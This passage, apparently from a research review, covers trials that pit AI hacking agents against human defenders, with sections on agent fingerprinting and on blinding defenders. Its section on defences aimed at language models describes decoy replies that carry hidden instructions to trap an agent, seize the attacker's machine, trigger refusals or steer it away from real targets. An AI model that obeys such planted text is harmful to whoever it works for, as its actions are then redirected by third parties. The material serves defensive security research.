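This description comes from a vendor that was about to sell the product. The company acknowledged that in its experiment the agents sometimes got stuck, chose poor routes or needed an operator to correct them, and it plans to have an expert supervise them. Some of the variety or sameness in the agents' behaviour would then come from the supervisor.

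*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) provides independent measurements of simpler attacks. Erdem ran four models 100 times each against a honeypot with a weak online shop, remote login and file server. The instructions and target stayed the same, and there were no defenders. Erdem compared the sequence of attack stages in each run.

| Model | Different sequences in 100 runs | Usual first target | How it typically fell short |
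|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | File server (82%) | Ran out of its 25 steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 69 | File server (63%) | Declared itself finished too early (52 runs) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | Web shop | Rarely did; broke into all three services in 85 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | Web shop | Overload at the provider cut runs short (39 runs) |

The first two columns show that GPT-4o mini almost never took the same course twice, yet it attacked the file server first in four runs out of five. A defender who had learned this pattern could usually predict its first target, but not its full route. Attacker-specific learning is therefore possible even against an agent that almost never repeats a whole run.

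The count of different sequences somewhat exaggerates the variety, because two runs that differ in a single stage count as different, just like two runs with nothing in common. Longer runs also have more chances to diverge, and GPT-4o mini averaged 24 steps to Qwen's 12. Claude's low count is unreliable because many of its runs stopped after about three steps, when there was little to tell them apart, and because it was mistakenly run with a higher randomness setting than the other models. Erdem's control program also pushed any model that got stuck on to the next stage, which made the runs more alike.

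An opening move helps to recognise an agent only if other agents open differently. Suppose a team knows that its intruder is equally likely to be GPT-4o mini, which targets the file server first in 82% of runs, or Qwen, which does so in 63%. If the intruder targets the file server first, the chance that it is GPT-4o mini rises only from 50% to 57% (0.82 / (0.82 + 0.63)). The team would do better to combine several habits, such as the opening move and a tendency to stop early.

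All four models are much less capable than the ones that now break into hardened ranges, and they needed only minutes for Erdem's target, while current tests can last many hours. Longer attacks give an agent more room to vary, but they also give defenders more behaviour to learn from. His results are a reason to measure how similar the attack runs are in any repeated test, and the attackers' logs are enough for that.

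### Telling one agent from another

Researchers have had some success in identifying the exact model behind an attack. Pasquini and colleagues ran agents using 15 different models against their decoy services, which offered valuable credentials to visitors who filled in forms and stated their model. On the two services that collected both names and text, software identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, mostly because the agents gave their model's name when a form required it. From writing style alone, the software was right 45% of the time on one service and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

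Writing style remained a fairly reliable clue to an agent's identity when the agent pursued a type of goal the software had not seen before or ran in a new harness. It was still informative when agents had instructions to hide their identity. The harness was also recognisable, and in a separate test with four harnesses the software named the right one in 92% of runs. A team could therefore recognise an attacker by its harness even after the testers replaced the model inside it.

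Identification is more accurate when there are few candidates. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that picked the right family of models in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent typed. It chose among seven families, with one model in each, in a single scenario. Similar methods work outside security. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) covers websites that identify the model behind a browsing agent from the order and timing of its clicks. The method assumes the site already knows the visitor is an agent, so the results don't measure how hard that is to detect. The paper treats separately the harder case in which some visitors are agents the site has never seen. Defending teams usually face this harder case, since they have to decide whether an intruder is one they have met before or a new one.

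*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that ten coding agents could be identified by their working habits, and that similar models, or models trained on another model's output, had more similar habits. If a trial uses two attackers built on closely related models, defenders may think they are the same attacker and use the same tactics against the second as they used against the first.

In these fingerprinting studies, software recognised agents by comparing them with labelled examples. A defending team relies on its memory and notes from a few sessions, and it probably has no form that makes intruders write paragraphs of text. But the network and the agent's goal are the same each time, which makes a habit such as always trying the file server first easier to notice. Testers could find out how many encounters people need to recognise an agent by asking each team after every session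 whether it had met this attacker before and how sure it was.

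## What defenders may do differently when they know the attacker is an AI

Knowing that the attacker is an AI, whether the defenders work it out or the testers tell them, changes a result only if the defenders then act differently. They could use defences that work on language models but not on people. They could watch for different things because they expect a different kind of intruder, perhaps one that is faster and makes stranger mistakes. Or they could put in more or less effort because their opponent is a machine.

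There is good evidence that defences aimed at language models can work, but it comes from tests without human defenders. It is mostly conjecture that defenders' expectations or effort would change if they knew the attacker was an AI. The closest evidence is a large experiment on attackers.

### Defences aimed at the language model

An AI agent chooses its next step from the text it reads, and defenders control much of that text. As *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) explains, misleading content in the network can therefore redirect an agent even when defenders have no access to its model.

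*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a defence against AI attackers. Mantis adds decoy services to a real machine, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. When an attacker breaks into a decoy, Mantis puts hidden instructions into the reply. These either lead the agent into an endless series of useless steps or get it to run a command that gives the defenders control of the attacker's computer. Mantis was over 95% effective against agents built on models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

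Developers have since trained models to resist such instructions, as shown by the 2026 models that refused to give their names to a decoy server. Newer defences rely more on believable surroundings than on direct commands. *AgentSnare* (2026) starts from the premise that advanced agents learn to recognise fixed decoys and return to the real target, so its system keeps adding decoy material as the agent explores. The honeypot in *AgentTrap* (2026) gives fake replies that build on one another and tries to make the agent hand over an access key from its own computer. It succeeded in 18.8% of runs.

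*Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes a test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud accounts. Tracebit planted phrases in a decoy password store to trigger the AI attacker's safety refusals and make it stop. In 152 runs with five models, the share in which the agent gained administrator control fell from 57% to 5%.

*Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes how Tracebit tried nine other techniques on seven models in October. One was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as traps. Four of the models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the added techniques, but in only 2 of 40 with the report. With all nine techniques in place, OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, although its runs lasted 81 minutes on average instead of 9.

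Tracebit had a strong stake in these results because it had called AI attackers an existential threat to a company like itself. In October it did only about ten runs per model and setting, all in one simulated cloud account. It also says that more capable models are harder to deceive, so the figures may not hold for the next generation of models.

### How people and models respond to the same bait

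A defence is specific to AI only if human attackers respond to it differently. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, compared AI models with human attackers in *Honeyquest for LLMs*, which the company summarises in *Hacking the Hackers*. They showed 21 models 174 snapshots of what an attacker sees when exploring a network, such as file listings and web server records. The models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps, making 10,962 decisions in all. The human figures came from an earlier study of 47 red-teamers.

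| | 21 models | 47 human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Took the planted bait | 78.5% | 37% |
| Correctly picked out real weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |
| Effect of bait on attacks against real weaknesses | No reliable change | 22% fewer |

Every model took the bait more often than the human average, at rates from 61% to 92%. Models that described a line as a likely trap still attacked it 73% of the time. This suggests that obvious bait works well for detecting an AI attacker but poorly for drawing it away from the real target.

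The size of the gap is less certain. The models marked more real weaknesses as well as more bait, so they may have marked more lines overall than people do. Marking an extra line in a questionnaire has no consequences, whereas touching a decoy on a live network can alert the defenders. Each model also answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory (hrbrmstrMD, 2026, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*).

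According to hrbrmstrMD, an earlier Tracebit study found that telling an AI attacker that decoys might be present sharply cut its success rate. In *Rouxii* (2026), Pasquini and colleagues report that an attacking agent correctly identified common honeypots in 19% of cases with ordinary instructions and in 97% when its instructions listed specific clues. One sentence about decoys in the agent's instructions could change how well the defenders' bait works. Testers write those instructions, so they should keep the wording about decoys the same in every session they compare.

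Some other defences work on people but not on AI agents. Inoue and Fry (2026), in *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM*, gave human security testers and an AI agent the same task for the software company GrammaTech. One defence monitored who opened a collapsed section of a web page. It worked well against people, but the agent read the page's full source code as soon as the page loaded, so it never had to open the section. A harshly worded pop-up, meant to put attackers off a particular approach, also failed because the agent had read the warning before taking the action that triggered it.

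The agent was also much more prone than people to base rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something is. GrammaTech's *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human and AI Based Penetration Testers* describes it as focusing on immediate signals, so a striking but implausible lure might work better on an agent than on a person. However, neither account gives sample sizes, and a different agent might read web pages differently.

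### When defenders need to know in order to benefit

A defence that works only on AI can work even if the defenders don't know that the attacker is one. Mantis uses control codes and comments that a screen doesn't display to hide its instructions from people, and it responds to anybody who breaks into a decoy. If a company left it running all year, AI attackers would do worse than human attackers on that network, whatever the defenders believed.

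Knowing the attacker's type matters when defenders have to choose between defenses. A team that expects an AI might spend its preparation time planting fake passwords, while a team that expects a person might rely on the page monitor that GrammaTech's agent bypassed. A team told the wrong type could therefore do worse than a team told nothing.

Defenders can use AI-specific measures only if the test allows them. The five people in the Swedish study could only switch a machine off or block its traffic, and both measures work the same way on any intruder. Sophos, a security vendor, argues that this is true of defence in general, because AI and human attackers use the same techniques and "the controls that stop one stop the other". That is surely right for switching off machines and cancelling stolen passwords. Testers who allow only such measures will largely remove the effect of AI-specific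 defences, but they will also understate what a well-prepared company could do.

### Expecting a faster or clumsier opponent

Defenders who know they face an AI may respond sooner. In the first Tracebit study, which covered ten models and 951 runs, the agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator control of a cloud account. Decoys gave a median of eight minutes' warning. A team that knows these figures might cut off a suspicious machine at the first alert instead of spending twenty minutes investigating.

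Defenders who expect an AI attacker to move fast may cut machines off from the network sooner. This could help against a fast agent, but it would also mean cutting off more machines over false alarms. An attack may also take many hours, as some runs on Zero Energy did, and defenders who expect everything to happen within minutes might relax after a quiet first hour while the agent is still at work.

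Expectations about mistakes could also mislead defenders. A team that expects an AI to invent names and abandon attempts might dismiss a careful intrusion as the work of a person. Extra information doesn't necessarily improve defence. Aref and colleagues gave half of their participants forecasts, which made no reliable difference.

"AI" can also describe very different opponents. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic investigated, people chose the targets and built the attack system, and the AI returned to them at various points for review and further direction. A defender told only that the attacker is an AI doesn't know whether a person might step in when the AI gets stuck.

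### What attackers did when they were told about decoys

The Tularosa study shows that information about an opponent's decoys can change how attackers behave in a realistic exercise. This is only analogous evidence for how defenders might behave when they know the attacker is an AI.

In *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, professional red-teamers each worked alone for a day on a copy of the same simulated network of 50 real machines. Some copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but which nobody could break into. Some participants with decoys and some without also read in their instructions, "There may be deception on the network."

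*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports these results, which cover 123 of the 139 participants. The last column of the table counts alerts from attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, against real machines.

| Group | People | Successful attacks reported, average | EternalBlue alerts, average |
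|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys hindered the attackers, and those who had both decoys and the warning made the least progress. Attackers who had the warning but no decoys had fewer reported successes, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant.

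The warning changed how people behaved when decoys were present. Those who had read it touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who hadn't. They also aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 against 1.7). But 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the others.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. They acknowledge that the shorter time to the first decoy could also mean the warning made the decoys worse at delaying people, but consider this less likely given their other results. In their earlier pilot studies, participants who were told specifically to expect decoys slowed down at first. Wording can therefore matter a lot, and "you may face an AI" and "you are facing an agent built on this model" could have opposite effects on defenders.

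Reading the warning didn't guarantee that people believed it. At the end of the first day, researchers rated each participant's belief that there had been deception on a scale from 1 (definitely none) to 5 (definitely some). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without. It was 3.21 for people who had read the warning and 2.58 for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants' beliefs seem to have depended more on what they encountered on the network than on what the researchers told them. Human defenders might likewise stop believing what they were told about an attacker once its behaviour contradicts it, which is a reason to record what each team believes as well as what it was told.

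The 2021 paper compares the groups on many measures but, for lack of space, leaves out the pairwise comparisons that weren't significant, so these results may look clearer than they were. The participants also faced no real consequences if they were caught, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that this may have made some of them less cautious.

### Effort against a machine

Defenders might try harder against an AI because they find it interesting or threatening, or give up sooner because they think a machine will win anyway. There seems to be no direct evidence about defenders either way.

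Defenders who know the attacker is an AI might find it easy to blame the AI when they lose, and change nothing. In the Tularosa study, 24% of participants in the group with both decoys and a warning about deception wrote end-of-day reports that described more failures than successes. That was slightly fewer than the 27% in the group with neither, although the group with both had made the least progress. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warning gave people an excuse. One participant who was warned but had no decoys on the network complained, "This network was filled with deception". *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that red-teamers who believed deception was in use were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

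Psychologists and economists have also studied how people treat opponents labelled as human or computer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People have generally rejected unfair offers less often when they came from a computer than from a person. A label alone can therefore change behaviour, but the usual explanation is largely anger at unfair treatment, which has little to do with containing an intruder. The finding gives no reason to expect defenders to put more effort, rather than less, into stopping an AI attacker.

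### Crossing the true type with the stated type

Testers can measure the effect of knowledge by using the Tularosa design on defenders. They vary what the attacker really is and, independently, what they tell the team. Chance decides which teams get which combination. Suppose the defenders contain the attacker in these shares of sessions (the numbers are invented):

| | Team told "AI" | Team told "human" |
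|---|---|---|
| AI attacker | 55% | 40% |
| Human attacker | 45% | 50% |

Teams told that they face an AI contain the AI attacker 10 points more often than the human one, while teams told that they face a human contain it 10 points less often. The two attackers are the same under both labels. If testers had used only one label for every session, they would have concluded that the AI was easier or harder to stop than the human, depending on the label.

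When defenders are always told the truth, the containment rate is 55% for the AI and 50% for the human, so the AI looks slightly easier to contain. Averaged over both labels, the rate is 47.5% for each attacker. Truthful labels alone therefore don't settle the matter, because each figure is correct but applies to a different situation. A company that has received a warning about an AI campaign is closest to the 55%, while one that wrongly assumes a person is behind the intrusion is closest to the 40%. Many companies get no label, and testers who want to know about them need a third column for teams that are told nothing.

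In the table, calling the AI attacker an AI raises its containment rate by 15 points, perhaps because the team plants the right bait. Calling the human attacker an AI lowers the rate by 5 points, perhaps because that bait is wasted on a human. Statisticians call the 20-point difference between these effects the interaction. It measures how much the label changes the comparison between the attackers, and it would be zero if the label had the same effect against both.

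Testers would need about 190 independent sessions for each of the four combinations, or roughly 770 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point interaction at the usual significance level. The whole Swedish study had 134. Measuring the time to containment instead could reduce the number needed, but a small trial would still detect only very large effects of knowing that the attacker is an AI.

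### The problem with false labels

Two of the four combinations involve telling defenders something untrue. People can't give fully informed consent to a session if the testers mislead them about what it contains. Managers might also judge a security team on the session's result, and its members might go back to work with false ideas about how AI attackers behave.

The Tularosa study was a milder case. The researchers told some participants that there might be deception when there was none, but that wording allowed for its absence. Participants knew beforehand that the exercise would measure defensive software on a simulated network. The institutions' ethics boards approved the design, and the researchers gave no performance data to participants' employers. It would be harder to justify telling defenders outright that the attacker is an AI when it is a person.

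Testers could ask defenders to agree in advance that some of what they hear may be inaccurate, and then tell them the truth afterwards. But teams that expect inaccurate information may ignore the label, and a team that learns it was misled will probably doubt the next one. In a series of runs, testers would therefore have to wait until the last session to correct a false label, or accept that they can mislead each team only once.

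Testers could avoid lying by telling teams the odds. For half of the sessions, they would choose the attacker by a draw with an 80% chance of an AI, and for the other half by a draw with an 80% chance of a human. Each team would hear the true odds for its session. In 200 sessions, about 20 teams would hear that the attacker was probably an AI but face a human, and about 20 would hear that it was probably a human but face an AI. Those groups are small, and hearing "probably an AI" may change defenders' behaviour less than hearing "an AI" would.

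## Blinding defenders to the type of attacker

Testers can blind defenders without misleading them by telling them nothing about the attacker and trying to stop them from working out whether it is an AI agent or a person. A team that doesn't know which it faces can't save its bait for the AI sessions, or relax during those sessions because its opponent is a machine.

Calling a trial "blinded" tells readers little unless the testers also state who was blinded and to what. Medical researchers use "double-blind" in many senses, so *Evaluating systematic reviews in urology* recommends that trial reports describe exactly who was blinded. In a test of AI attackers, blinding matters for four groups.

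| Group | What knowing the attacker type could change | Can testers blind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Which defences they choose and how hard they try | Only if the attacker's behaviour doesn't give it away |
| Referees, who run the session and answer questions | Hints to defenders, and the decision to end a session | Sometimes, if they follow the session through edited logs |
| Scorers | Judgement calls, such as when the defenders had "contained" the attacker | Usually |
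| Analysts | Which sessions they exclude and which statistics they choose | Yes, by calling the attackers X and Y until the analysis is finished |

The people who operate the attackers always know the type, so they should have no contact with the defenders.

If a trial compares two AI agents, testers can tell every team that it faces an AI and hide only which one. This is easier than hiding whether the attacker is an AI, and it still keeps the comparison fair. But such a trial can't show how either agent would do against defenders who didn't expect an AI.

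### Covert testing hides the test itself

Security testers have long blinded defenders, but usually to whether a test is happening. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a covert test as one that senior managers know about and approve but the organisation's IT staff don't know about. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which covers tests of banks and other financial firms, also keeps defenders uninformed. Only a small control team inside the firm knows. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the control team tells the defenders about it afterwards. If an employee catches the testers earlier, the control team looks for a way to continue without revealing the test.

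A test can be covert without blinding defenders to the type of attacker. Defenders in a covert test might quickly notice that the intruder is an AI agent and still believe that it belongs to a real criminal. On a range, defenders know they are being tested but may not know what kind of attacker they face. Even when blinded in this way, they are still more alert because they know about the test. NIST considers covert tests a better guide to everyday security because staff have no heightened awareness.

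Covert tests are poorly suited to repeated runs, though. The ECB expects firms to run one about every three years, and defenders who have just been through one will suspect the next. Testers also can't ask defenders partway through what kind of attacker they think they are facing, because the question would reveal the test.

Defenders who know about a test can make it less realistic. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an AI agent and human professionals attacked the same live network. The IT team knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how the attackers compared at finding weaknesses, but not how they would fare against a real defence.

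### How testers hide the type of attacker

Blinding defenders mostly means making the sessions look alike in everything except the attacker's behaviour. Every team should get the same written instructions, for example "An attacker will try to reach the payroll server. It may be a person or an AI agent."

*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials in which some women had the real procedure and others had a closely matched sham. Endometrial scratching is a small biopsy of the womb lining that doctors have tried as a way to help women conceive. The clinicians knew which procedure each woman was having, so they made both last about the same time, gave the same instructions, and distracted every patient in the same way, for example by asking her to cough.

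The AI agent and the human red team should start from the same machine, with the same access and the same range of internet addresses. If the agent connects from a cloud provider and the red team from its office, defenders can quickly tell them apart by address. Tool names and version numbers can also reveal the type of attacker.

Session length is harder to match because people need sleep, while some AI runs on Zero Energy lasted well over a day. Testers can set a length that both kinds of attacker can sustain, or have the human red team work in shifts. They should also keep the range running until the scheduled end even if the attacker stops early. Otherwise a session would stand out if the agent wrongly decided it had finished and stopped after 20 minutes.

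The order of the sessions should be random, and nobody in contact with the defenders should know it. Defenders would easily notice if AI and human attackers alternated. They would also easily notice if every set of four sessions contained two of each, because a team that has recognised the first three then knows the fourth. Lensen and colleagues used a computer that revealed each assignment only at the last moment, and they varied the size of the sets between eight and ten.

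Someone outside the trial team can edit the logs before referees and scorers see them, removing source addresses, tool names and any text the attacker wrote, since its style may identify a language model. Scorers need exact times to work out how long containment took, but could also use them to see how fast the attacker typed. Software could calculate the containment time from the full logs and give scorers only the order of events.

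### When behaviour gives the attacker away

Even careful matching fails if the treatment itself is recognisable, as drug researchers have often found. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* reports that a trial of zinc against the common cold lost its blinding because zinc has a distinctive taste.

In the trials of Lensen and colleagues, women could often tell from the pain that they had received the real procedure. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the pain of the real procedure 4.5 on average and that of the sham 1.4. Of the 69 women who had the real procedure and felt more pain than average, 57 (83%) guessed correctly that it was real. Of the 70 who felt less, 32 (46%) did. Defenders can recognize an AI attacker in the same way. Testers can hide the agent's address, but not its speed or odd mistakes, which are part of the attack.

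Two medical trials succeeded in hiding an AI from the doctors reviewing its work. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) gave cardiologists 3,495 heart scans, each with an initial measurement by either an AI or a human technician, chosen at random. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly in 32% of cases, guessed wrong in 24% and were unsure in 43%. In a similar trial with brain scans of newborns, *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists were right in 27% of cases, wrong in 25% and unsure in 48%.

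Defenders have much more evidence about the type of attacker than these doctors had about who made a drawing. A cardiologist judged one finished drawing, usually in about a minute, while a defending team may watch an attacker work for hours. He et al. also restricted the AI to keep the blinding. It could have marked every heartbeat in the recording, but they showed its work on only one. This made the trial only slightly less realistic, because many busy clinics also measure a single heartbeat. Restricting an AI attacker to keep defenders blinded could make a test much less realistic.

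### The pacing dilemma

An AI agent may react to each result within a second or two for hours on end, which no person can do. Testers could slow it down to hide this, but the argument against doing so goes as follows:

1. If defenders recognise the AI, they may defend differently, so testers need to keep them from recognising it.
2. The agent's speed gives it away.
3. Testers can hide its speed only by slowing it down.
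4. Speed is part of what makes the agent dangerous, so a slower agent is a weaker attacker.

It follows that testers can have a blinded test of the wrong attacker or an unblinded test of the right one.

Suppose an agent needs 300 commands to reach its goal, and the defenders usually take 40 minutes to stop an intruder. At 5 seconds per command, the agent finishes in 25 minutes and usually wins. If the testers add a 15-second pause to every command, it takes 100 minutes and usually loses. The pause changes the result even though the defenders know the same things in both cases.

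Defenders can identify the AI agent by its speed only if the other attackers look slower in the logs, and they may not if the human red team uses automated scanners. Speed is probably most revealing in the parts of an attack where a person would have to stop and read.

Testers could also hide the agent's speed without slowing it down. Drug researchers sometimes use an active placebo, a pill that causes side effects similar to the drug's without treating the illness. Testers could likewise give the human red team scripts that run prepared commands in quick bursts, or run harmless automated scans in every session. The extra noise would make every session harder for the defenders, though, and it might help one type of attacker more than the other.

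A slower agent also isn't always weaker. NIST points out that covert testers have to slow their scans to stay "under the radar" of the security staff. A paced agent might therefore set off fewer alerts and do better than the original, especially in a long session. Whether pacing helps or hurts the agent, the test no longer measures the original attacker.

Pacing can fail to keep defenders blinded because it doesn't change the agent's writing style or habits. Testers who use pacing should build the pauses into the harness, because instructing the agent to act like a person may not be enough.

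### Ways out of the dilemma

Testers can partially blind defenders by hiding everything they can without changing the attacker, including its address, entry point and schedule. Some teams will still recognise the AI, so the result averages over teams that knew and teams that didn't, in proportions that the testers can't control. Analysing only the teams that didn't recognise it could bias the result, because those teams may be less skilled and would then lose more often anyway.

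Another option is to blind only the scorers, which requires no change to the attacker. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites studies that found exaggerated treatment effects when the people measuring the results knew who had received which treatment. *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials* cites a review of 103 trials without full blinding, in which only 22% blinded the people who measured the outcome, although 66% could have.

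Blinded scorers help most where the result depends on judgement. They matter less for plain facts, such as whether the attacker reached the payroll server, than for deciding whether an outage came from the attacker, a defender's countermeasure or a fault in the range. Drug trials need a similar judgement about whether the drug made a patient ill. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a review of 184 trials, 89% of which didn't report who had made that judgement.

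Blinding scorers does little if they rely on the defenders' own accounts, for example of when they first noticed the intruder. *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials* describes this problem in trials of exercise for knee arthritis. Slightly more than half of the trials reported blinded assessors, but the main results were the patients' own ratings of pain, and hardly any trials had blinded the patients.

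With more money, testers can run the agent both paced and at full speed. They should add a paced condition in which they tell the team that the attacker is an AI, as these invented results show:

| Condition | Attacker reaches its goal |
|---|---|
| Paced, type hidden | 40% |
| Paced, team told it is an AI | 30% |
| Full speed, team told it is an AI | 50% |

When defenders know they face an AI, its success rate falls by 10 points (from 40% to 30%). Running the AI at full speed then raises the rate by 20 points (from 30% to 50%). Without the middle row, testers would see only the rise from 40% to 50% and underestimate how much speed helps the attacker. These comparisons need many sessions. Detecting the 20-point difference with 80% probability takes about 90 independent sessions in each condition, and detecting the 10-point difference takes about 350.

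Some testers may not face the dilemma, because it assumes they want a result without the effect of recognition. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* notes that blinding moves a trial away from real-world conditions, so it suits trials of whether a treatment can work in an ideal setting better than trials meant to resemble routine practice. If a bank wants to know how it would do against a full-speed agent, its staff would see that speed in a real attack too, so the result should include the effect of whatever they conclude from it. Even so, an unblinded trial probably overstates how readily defenders would recognize an AI, because defenders in a trial already half expect one.

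### Measuring how well the blinding worked

Testers can check the blinding by asking each team, "Was the attacker an AI, a person, or don't you know?" The usual summary is Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each arm, meaning all the sessions with one type of attacker:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

It runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. It is 0 when right and wrong guesses balance.

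Suppose a trial has 20 AI sessions and 20 human sessions, with one answer for each.

| Arm | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacker | 14 | 3 | 3 | (14 − 3) / 20 = 0.55 |
| Human attacker | 9 | 6 | 5 | (9 − 6) / 20 = 0.15 |

One way to read 0.55 is that the blinding failed in 11 of the 20 AI sessions because defenders really recognised the AI. In the other nine, they answered as people with no information might, with three right guesses, three wrong guesses and three "don't know" answers. On the same reading, 0.15 means that defenders recognised the human attacker in only 3 of 20 sessions.

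Both values are uncertain with so few sessions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.87 for the AI arm and from −0.22 to 0.52 for the human arm. The defenders almost certainly did better than chance against the AI, but the human result is consistent with anything from a slight tendency to guess wrong to frequent recognition. If the same few teams supplied all the answers, the uncertainty is greater. Small medical trials also have wide intervals. In *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, an index of 0.27 from 11 patients had an interval from −0.24 to 0.78.

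Researchers often treat a blinding index between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding. He and colleagues did so, with an index of 0.088 for the AI group and 0.075 for the technicians. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) mention a looser limit of 0.3 in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. They call both limits ad hoc and advise readers to look at the estimate and its interval instead. By the 0.2 rule, the 0.15 in the example would pass as successful blinding, although the data can't rule out 0.5.

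The index for a single arm can be misleading. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received the sham also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Almost everybody in both groups believed they had received the real treatment. Similarly, a team that calls every attacker an AI would score 1 in AI sessions and −1 in human sessions without being able to tell them apart.

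Adding the two indices shows this pattern, since the sum is near 0 when both groups guess alike. The sum was 0.19 for the acupuncture trial. In the example above it is 0.70, because teams answered "AI" in 14 of 20 AI sessions but in 6 of 20 human sessions.

Researchers disagree about how to count "don't know" answers. Suppose that in each arm 15 of 100 teams recognise the attacker and 85 say they don't know. An older measure, the James index, gives "don't know" answers the most weight and comes out at 0.85, close to its perfect score of 1. A newer one, the Simple index, excludes them and comes out at 1, its worst value. Bang's index is 0.15 in each arm. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues regard the three measures as complementary. Testers can also ask undecided teams for their best guess. When researchers did this in a statin trial, 79 of the undecided patients on the drug guessed that they were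 taking it and 86 guessed that they weren't, so most of them probably had no idea.

### Asking before the result is known

Lensen and colleagues show why it matters when participants are asked to guess their treatment. They randomly assigned women to guess whether their procedure had been real or sham either soon afterwards or three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant. Among the late guessers who had received the real procedure, all 9 who were pregnant thought it had been real, compared with 29 of the 57 who were not. In the sham group, 5 of the 8 pregnant women thought they had received the real procedure, compared with 15 of the other 62. The trials found no evidence that the procedure affects pregnancy. The women seem to have expected it to help and inferred their treatment from whether they became pregnant.

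Defenders could easily do the same. If they expect AI attackers to be very strong, they will tend to guess "AI" after losing and "human" after winning. An AI agent that usually wins would then seem recognisable even if its behaviour looked exactly like a person's.

Testers should therefore ask while the outcome is still open, at the same minute in every session. If an attack is as fast as those in Tracebit's tests, they may have only a few minutes to do so. Asking early can miss teams that recognise the attacker later, but asking repeatedly may encourage defenders to look for clues. Testers can instead ask some teams early and others late, which shows how much the answers change without asking anyone twice. Lensen and colleagues compared two such groups, but they also asked the early group again at the end. Of the 113 women who answered both times, 85 gave the same guess.

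The researchers also asked for the reason behind each guess and sorted the replies into categories such as pain, extra instruments, staff attitude and hunch. Testers can use defenders' reasons to find out what revealed the attacker's type. It may have been the attacker's own behaviour, such as typing too fast, or something testers can fix before the next session, such as a referee who seemed nervous.

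### Whether to test the blinding at all

Only 31 (2%) of 1,599 blinded medical trials reported testing whether the blinding worked, according to an analysis cited in *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, once recommended such a test, but the 2010 revision dropped the recommendation.

The main objection is that a correct guess doesn't prove bias. According to the same review of sham controls, patients may guess correctly because the treatment works and they feel better. Discounting the result for that reason would be a mistake. Asking early avoids part of the problem, but early answers don't show whether the blinding holds for the rest of the trial.

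*Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* shows how hard it is to interpret participants' guesses about which treatment they received. It covers 98 people with chronic back pain who received either spinal manipulation or a placebo version. The sum of the two Bang indices was 0.13, which suggests that the blinding worked overall. Yet the treatment appeared markedly more effective among participants who had guessed correctly, and the indices varied with how well people had responded. The guesses alone can't show whether knowing the treatment improved the results or good results led people to guess that they had received the treatment.

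*TIDieR-Placebo*, a checklist for describing placebos, asks researchers to report whether they measured blinding but says that a poor result doesn't invalidate the trial. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* argues that drug trials that skip this measurement miss a chance to assess an important driver of placebo effects, but acknowledges that there is no established way to ask about blinding or analyse the answers.

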